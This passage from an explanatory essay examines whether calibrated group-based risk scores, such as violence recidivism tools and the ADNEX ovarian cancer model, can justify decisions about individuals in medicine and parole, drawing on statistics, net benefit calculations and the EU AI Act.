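Imrey and Dawid call these individual intervals meaningless in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2014). In Wilson's formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the proportion. A sample of one can only have a proportion of 0% or 100%, so an estimate of 50% cannot come from a sample with n = 1.

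The formula is unreliable for one person even when the outcome entered is one that can occur. It gives a 95% interval of 0% to 79% if the person does not reoffend and 21% to 100% if they do. If the true risk is 20%, only the first interval contains it, so the supposed 95% interval is right only 80% of the time.

A more basic objection is that the formula gives a range for the rate in a group, whatever the value of n. A smaller n means only that the researcher knows less about that rate. The VRAG figure of 35% came from 116 people, and it doesn't become less certain when a psychologist applies it to one more person.

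Imrey and Dawid argue that no formula can give the margin for an individual if each person in the data has only one outcome, because, as in the rain example, the records would be the same whether everyone's risk was 60% or 60% of people were certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. Researchers could tell these cases apart if they could observe the same people repeatedly. If they observed ten people over five separate periods, anyone certain to reoffend, or certain not to, would have the same result every time. Someone with a steady risk of 60% would have five identical results only about 9% of the time.

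Doctors can estimate individual risks this way for migraines or epileptic seizures, as long as the condition is stable. Researchers have interviewed 132 people with mental illness every week about events including violence. But a court can't release a prisoner several times to see how often he attacks someone.

Imrey and Dawid distinguish *individualised* risk, the rate among people who share certain characteristics, from *individual* risk, which belongs to one unique person. Risk tools provide only individualised risk. Studying more people can make its margin of error as narrow as one likes, but the data contain no information about individual risk.

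Hanson and Howard had already objected in 2010 that individual confidence intervals don't show decision-makers how accurate an assessment is. The table above illustrates why. With n set to 1, any estimate of 50% has an interval of 5% to 95%, whether the tool's developers studied 50 people or 50,000, and whether or not its scores are calibrated.

Hart and Cooke returned to the question in 2013 with new data and another method. They followed 90 Canadians convicted of sexual crimes, 16 of whom were investigated for, charged with or convicted of another such offence. They used logistic regression to calculate a risk and a margin of error for each score, and the margins were wide. This answers the complaint about Wilson's formula, because the regression intervals are valid. But Imrey and Dawid point out that they are intervals for the average risk of everyone with a given score. The intervals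 were wide because the model had four predictors and the data contained only 16 events, and they would shrink with more data.

The critics are clearly right about the statistics, but courts can't conclude from their reasoning that an individual's risk is close to his score. The Wisconsin warning about particular individuals is therefore sound, even though the interval of 3% to 91% is not. In Ewert, Hart's successful evidence concerned the lack of validation and didn't depend on individual intervals.

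### Is a judge's estimate more individual?

If courts insisted on a narrow margin of error for each person's risk, they would have to give up every method of assessing risk, including human judgment. A judge who thinks that a 45-year-old with a steady job is unlikely to reoffend is also drawing on other cases, but from memory rather than from a count. That memory may be skewed, because judges see the people who return to court and seldom hear about those who don't.

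Judges have an advantage over risk tools because they can use any fact. Imrey and Dawid give the examples of a physical incapacity and a brain lesion. If a man with a long record of burglary has had a stroke and can no longer walk, a tool that lacks a question about mobility will give him the same score as before. A judge will see that the score is too high, but will still be relying on general knowledge of what people who can't walk are able to do. The judge's estimate is more individualised than the tool's because it takes in one more relevant fact, but it still depends on what is true of others.

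Evidence is needed to determine whether this advantage makes judges more accurate overall. The Indiana judges cited research in which tools predicted reoffending better than officers' judgment did. Imrey and Dawid report that across many fields, statistical predictions have usually matched or beaten those of experts. They describe the evidence on tools that predict violence as mixed, and note signs that developers who evaluate their own tools may have biased it. They also warn against judging by anecdotes, because cases in which an expert saw what the tool missed are easier to notice than those in which the expert was wrong.

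Overrides, in which staff change the risk level a tool assigns, can be used to test whether the staff's extra facts improve on the tool's estimate. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. Suppose staff lower the risk level of 100 people whom a calibrated tool scored at 40%. If about 40 of them reoffend, the extra facts did not help. If only 20 do, the staff found a real difference that the tool had missed. Agencies can run this check only if they record both the original score and the change.

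### The rules in the European Union and Spain

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of the objection to group data. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. According to its preamble, people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

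RisCanvi probably falls outside the ban, because it also uses a prisoner's criminal history and staff make the final assessment. It is less clear whether a formula as simple as RisCanvi's counts as an AI system. If it does, it would probably be "high-risk", a category that includes tools that police and prison authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending.

The duties for high-risk systems address the other two complaints. Developers must use data that are suitably representative of the people the system will assess, which was the issue in Ewert. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role, which would have given Loomis more information than he had, though not necessarily the formula. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for this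 category to December 2027 at the latest.

Spanish law, by contrast, requires a prediction about the individual. Under Article 67 of the General Penitentiary Law of 1979, staff must include a "probability judgment" in a prisoner's final report. Officials take this judgment into account when they consider conditional release.

Taken literally, the article calls for an individual risk, but staff can provide only an individualised one, based on RisCanvi's result and what else they know about the prisoner. Their judgments could be tested for calibration as a group, but only if staff expressed them as numbers or fixed categories. A phrase such as "reoffending is unlikely" can't be compared with a frequency until someone specifies how unlikely it is.

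## Whether good decisions need individually correct estimates

A woman with an ovarian mass may accept that her score is well calibrated and still object that the surgeon will be operating on her, not on a group. A prisoner can make the same complaint about parole. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A decision about surgery or release concerns one person.
2. The right decision depends on that person's own correct probability.
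3. A calibrated score need not equal that probability.
4. A calibrated score therefore can't support the decision.

The first and third premises are true. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 women who scored 20% had a risk of 5% and half had a risk of 35%, so a calibrated score was wrong for all of them. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the second premise.

### What a right decision requires

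In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) quotes an extreme version of the second premise from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport argued in 1942 that each young offender is already certain of either reoffending or "going straight", whatever the rate among similar people. If 0 and 1 are the only correct probabilities, nobody has ever had the probability needed to make a right decision.

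In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to doctors who made a similar argument. He wrote that if every patient is unique, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". A doctor who recommends a treatment because it helped three earlier patients is also reasoning from a group, though a very small one.

The second premise also uses "right" ambiguously. If the right decision is the one that turns out best, even a correct probability can't guarantee it. A surgeon who operates on a woman with a true risk of 35% will usually find a benign mass. If the right decision is the best one given the evidence, the surgeon needs to use the evidence well, and can do so without knowing the woman's true risk.

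Choosing the best treatment for a woman's true risk doesn't require knowing that risk exactly. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, points out that a doctor choosing between two treatments only has to know which has the higher expected benefit. For ovarian surgery with a 10% threshold, that means knowing whether the risk is above or below 10%. A woman with a score of 67.6% would get the same recommendation whether her true risk was 30% or 95%.

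This weakens the second premise but doesn't remove the problem, because a score of 20% is on the wrong side of the threshold for the 500 women whose risk is 5%. Anyone who defends calibrated scores therefore has to explain why a surgeon should act on a score that may be on the wrong side of the threshold for the patient.

### The best rule for someone who has only the score

Take everyone with a calibrated score of s. A surgeon who knows only the score can't tell these women apart, so the only options are to operate on all of them, on none of them, or on a randomly chosen share q. As before, B is the benefit of acting when the person has the outcome and H is the harm of acting when the person does not. Because the score is calibrated, a share s of the women have a malignancy, and the average gain per woman is

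q × [s × B − (1 − s) × H].

The bracket is positive if s is above H/(B + H), which is the usual threshold t, and negative if s is below it. It is therefore best to operate on everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. Since this holds at each score separately, no other rule that uses only the score can have a better expected total. This is the simplest case of Perez-Lebel and colleagues' theorem on recalibrated scores.

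The derivation uses the malignancy rate among women with the same score but no individual woman's probability. In the example, B is nine times H, so the expected results for the 1,000 women are:

| Policy | Malignancies operated on | Needless operations | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate on a random half | 100 | 400 | 500 × H |
| Operate on everyone | 200 | 800 | 1,000 × H |
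| Use the further test and operate on the 35% group | 175 | 325 | 1,250 × H |

Without the test, operating on everyone is best, even though every score is off by 15 percentage points. The last row shows that more accurate estimates would still be worth having.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees of perfect calibration, which hold however harmful each kind of error is. "No regrets" means that people who act as if the scores were correct could not do better on average by responding to them differently. "No surprises" means that their average result is the same as if every score had been individually correct. The surgeon who operates on all 1,000 women gains 1,000 × H, exactly as if each woman's risk had been 20%.

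These guarantees compare only rules that use the same score. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that they hold even for a score that gives everyone the base rate. A hospital therefore also needs to measure how much a model improves decisions.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures this by counting the results of a policy. If N people take part in a validation study, TP is the number of people with the outcome on whom the policy acts, and FP is the number without it on whom the policy acts, then

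net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t).

The last factor converts needless operations into the same units as treated malignancies. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, because nine needless operations cancel out one malignancy treated. For the 894 women in the ADNEX validation, Van Calster and colleagues report 414 true positives and 164 false positives at this threshold, so the net benefit is

414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

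This number means little until it is set beside the alternatives:

| Policy | Malignancies treated | Needless operations | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| ADNEX at 10% | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Perfect prediction | 434 | 0 | 0.485 |

Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX avoids 296 needless operations but misses 20 malignancies, which the surgeon considers as bad as 180 needless operations. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 116 needless operations, or about 13 for every 100 women. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX also did better than both default policies at every other threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable.

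The original ADNEX scores achieved this even though they were too low on average. A single threshold divides women into two groups, and the exact scores within each group don't affect the net benefit. Changing every score above 10% to 100%, and every score below it to 0%, would leave the net benefit at 0.443. Calibration matters more when patients have different thresholds. If one woman wants advanced surgery at a risk of 5% and another only at 40%, both can rely on the same model only if its scores are about right at both points.

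### Useful for a population, uncertain for a person

Barreñada and colleagues found that their 59,400 models often gave the same woman very different scores, but they still think doctors should use good models. They acknowledge that it may seem paradoxical for a model with untrustworthy individual estimates to improve results across a population. In their view, a model's usefulness across the population is enough to justify a policy based on it.

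As the derivation shows, a policy can produce good results without individually correct estimates because it is right more often, or in more important cases, than the alternatives. But the hospital needs evidence about the model it will use, in patients like its own, since some models in the experiment gave worse results than operating on everyone.

The population result also gives each woman a reason to follow the policy. A woman with a score of 20% doesn't know whether she is in the 5% group or the 35% group. If the score is her only evidence and she weighs the harms as the surgeon does, surgery also has the better expected result for her. Barreñada and colleagues add that her treatment can be personal even if the estimate is not, because she and her doctor can discuss what matters to her.

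### When the doctor or judge knows more

Jessica Hullman (2024), in a blog post on calibration and decision-making, argues that it is close to a tautology to say calibrated scores are optimal. If we judge decisions by their expected value and the decision maker can use only the score, trusting a calibrated score has to be best. In practice, a surgeon has usually examined the patient and so rarely has only the score. Hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect them to notice things the model can't detect.

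Some facts plainly override a score, like the burglar's stroke in the earlier example. Recht retells a case from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays has a broken leg this week.

Most extra facts are harder to use. Suppose a woman has a score of 8% and has also lost weight, which doubles the odds of malignancy among women in general. Doubling her odds would raise her risk to about 15%, above the 10% threshold. But if weight loss occurs mainly in women with high CA-125 levels, her score already includes most of that information, and her risk might be only 9%. The surgeon can't tell which figure is closer just from knowing that the score is calibrated. Hullman cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that someone with additional information can't always find the best policy using calibrated predictions.

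People also tend to use extra information badly. Recht describes a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and clinicians. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, about equally accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes an earlier review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who found that giving clinicians information the rule lacked often didn't narrow the gap in accuracy. The 2024 paper cautions that this doesn't prove doctors should have to follow guidelines instead of using their judgement. Predicting an outcome accurately is only part of choosing a treatment.

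Recht thinks the statistical rules win almost by definition. If the future resembles the past and everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy, the best method is to use the rule that was most accurate on average in past cases. The results therefore can't persuade someone who rejects averages from the start. Average accuracy can still be a reasonable standard, since a single outcome can't show whether a prediction was reasonable.

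Doctors may also have to defend a single decision rather than their average results. Hullman notes that a doctor accused of negligence may need to show that no better decision was possible with the information available. A model's net benefit would be a weak defence if the patient's notes mentioned a decisive fact that the model didn't include.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Statins can prevent the heart attack that a model predicts, and supervision can prevent an offence, whereas advanced surgery can't change whether a tumour was malignant. When an intervention can change the predicted outcome, Manski's general rule requires two probabilities for each person, one with the intervention and one without it.

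A high risk does not guarantee a large benefit from treatment. Suppose a drug lowers one man's risk of a heart attack from 20% to 19% and another's from 10% to 5%. If both consider taking the drug as bad as two extra percentage points of risk, only the second should take it. A rule that treats everyone with a risk above 15% would treat only the first, even if both risk estimates were individually correct. The doctor needs to estimate how much the drug would change each man's risk, and a better estimate of his risk without the drug would not provide that.

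van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how much harm the confusion can do. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited most.

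With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results could be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model now ranks patients better because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working well.

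A model's measured performance can also fall because the model helped patients. If doctors give statins to people with high scores and prevent many of their heart attacks, the scores will be worse at separating people who have heart attacks from those who don't. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking calibration would expose the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model would predict 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But staying calibrated isn't a sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. If the same score matches a group's outcome rate both before and after deployment, the model hasn't improved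 that rate.

This result is narrower than the paper's summary suggests in calling such models "useless for decision-making". The proof assumes that all patients used to get the same treatment and that the model uses one yes-or-no feature. With more features, improvements for some people could cancel out harm to others with the same score. The conclusion also applies only when treatment is meant to change the predicted outcome. ADNEX can remain calibrated and still be useful because surgeons use it to improve survival, not to change which tumours are malignant.

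Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test of whether a model helps is a cluster randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which doctors can use the model, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. The trial measures average results, so it can show that a model leads to better decisions without establishing the correct probability for any patient.

### Why the cause of miscalibration matters

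Suppose the cancer centre notices that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive and lowers their predicted survival from 40% to 20%. The model is calibrated again, but the new estimate makes radiotherapy look even more futile for the patients who need it.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, warn against adjusting a model before finding out why its scores are wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence from Hospital A that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates it. Whether the original or the recalibrated model is better for another hospital depends on which grading method that hospital uses. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model will soon be better even there.

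Changes in medical care can make a model's risk estimates too low or too high. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer partly because doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples in a biopsy instead of six, which found more cancers. Another, for heart disease and related conditions, overestimated risk in a later group of Australians, who were more likely to be taking statins and blood pressure drugs. Recalibrating the second model would improve its forecasts under current treatment. But a doctor who used the lower score to decide whether a new patient needed a statin could end up withholding the drug because it had lowered other patients' risk.

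Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration once the cause is known, and they admit that finding the cause takes expertise and data that many hospitals lack. A hospital whose scores are off by a factor of two may reasonably correct them while it investigates, provided that treatment didn't cause the change in outcomes.

### How people respond to calibrated scores

The optimality result also assumes that people act on a probability as the formula recommends. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested how non-experts respond. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, both before and after seeing a model's estimate of the probability that the borrower would repay. Everyone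 judged 20 cases and saw the outcome after each.

Participants saw one of five kinds of score. Some saw the raw output of a neural network, and others saw the same output after isotonic regression, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Recalibration did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the model. The correlation between their decisions and the scores rose very slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans.

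A third group saw calibrated scores that the researchers had deliberately distorted. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Under the researchers' settings for the theory, people would respond to a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. The researchers therefore adjusted each score so that people should perceive it as the calibrated one. For example, they showed a risk of 10% as about 4.5%. In both experiments, decisions followed these scores more closely than they followed the ordinary calibrated ones.

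The study doesn't show that calibration is useless to people. A correlation measures whether decisions rise and fall with the scores, and recalibration mostly shifts the scores without changing their order. The experiment would therefore have missed the main expected benefit of calibration, that more people act on the correct side of their threshold. The study also doesn't show that the distorted scores led to better decisions, only that decisions matched those scores more closely. Most participants had little or nothing at stake, and none were deciding about surgery or prison.

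A doctor who used the same correction would tell a woman with a 10% risk of cancer that her risk was under 5%. Her response might be closer to what the formula recommends, but the doctor would have misled her, and she could no longer use the number to make her own choice. Stating the risk as a count, such as 10 women in 100, would at least be honest, though this experiment didn't test it.

### From patients to defendants

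The same threshold rule gives the best expected results overall in parole decisions, once the board has decided how to weigh needlessly refusing parole against releasing someone who commits a new crime. Whether this justifies the decision to the prisoner is a separate question.

One reason to treat medicine and sentencing alike is that judges, like doctors, can't avoid reasoning from other cases. Accurate group statistics can also help prisoners. Recht describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men on parole in Illinois in the 1920s by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system, and a parole board that trusted such figures could release more prisoners with high scores at little risk to the public.

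Doctors don't always put the individual patient first either. During a pandemic, a hospital short of ventilators may give them to the patients most likely to survive. A patient with a low predicted chance of survival then goes without a ventilator for someone else's benefit, much as a prisoner loses freedom for the benefit of others.

In ordinary medicine, though, the same person receives the benefit B and bears the harm H. The woman with a score of 20% may have a needless operation, but she accepts that risk to make an undertreated cancer less likely. She can also choose a different threshold or refuse surgery. When a parole board refuses release, most of B goes to possible victims and H falls on the prisoner. He may expect to lose from the policy whatever his score and however good the overall result, and he cannot choose the threshold or decline.

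Mistakes are also harder to discover. A pathologist can tell the surgeon that a mass was benign, but nobody can observe what a detained man would have done if released. Hullman notes in a reply to a reader that researchers can't see what would have happened to defendants if judges had decided differently. A parole board can therefore count the crimes committed by people it released, but not the people it kept in prison needlessly.

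These differences matter less when the prisoner stands to gain. A score that helps staff offer him drug treatment or an earlier release works much like a medical one, especially if he can turn the offer down. Refusing him parole because of a score is harder to justify, although he is still serving a sentence that a court imposed for a past crime. Extending his detention beyond that sentence on the same basis would be even harder to justify, since protecting others would be the only reason for it.

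A more accurate estimate would not settle this last objection. Suppose a board somehow knew that a prisoner's own risk of reoffending was exactly 40%, so that it had the individually correct probability the original argument requires. Keeping him in prison would still take away his freedom in order to protect other people from a crime he would probably never commit.
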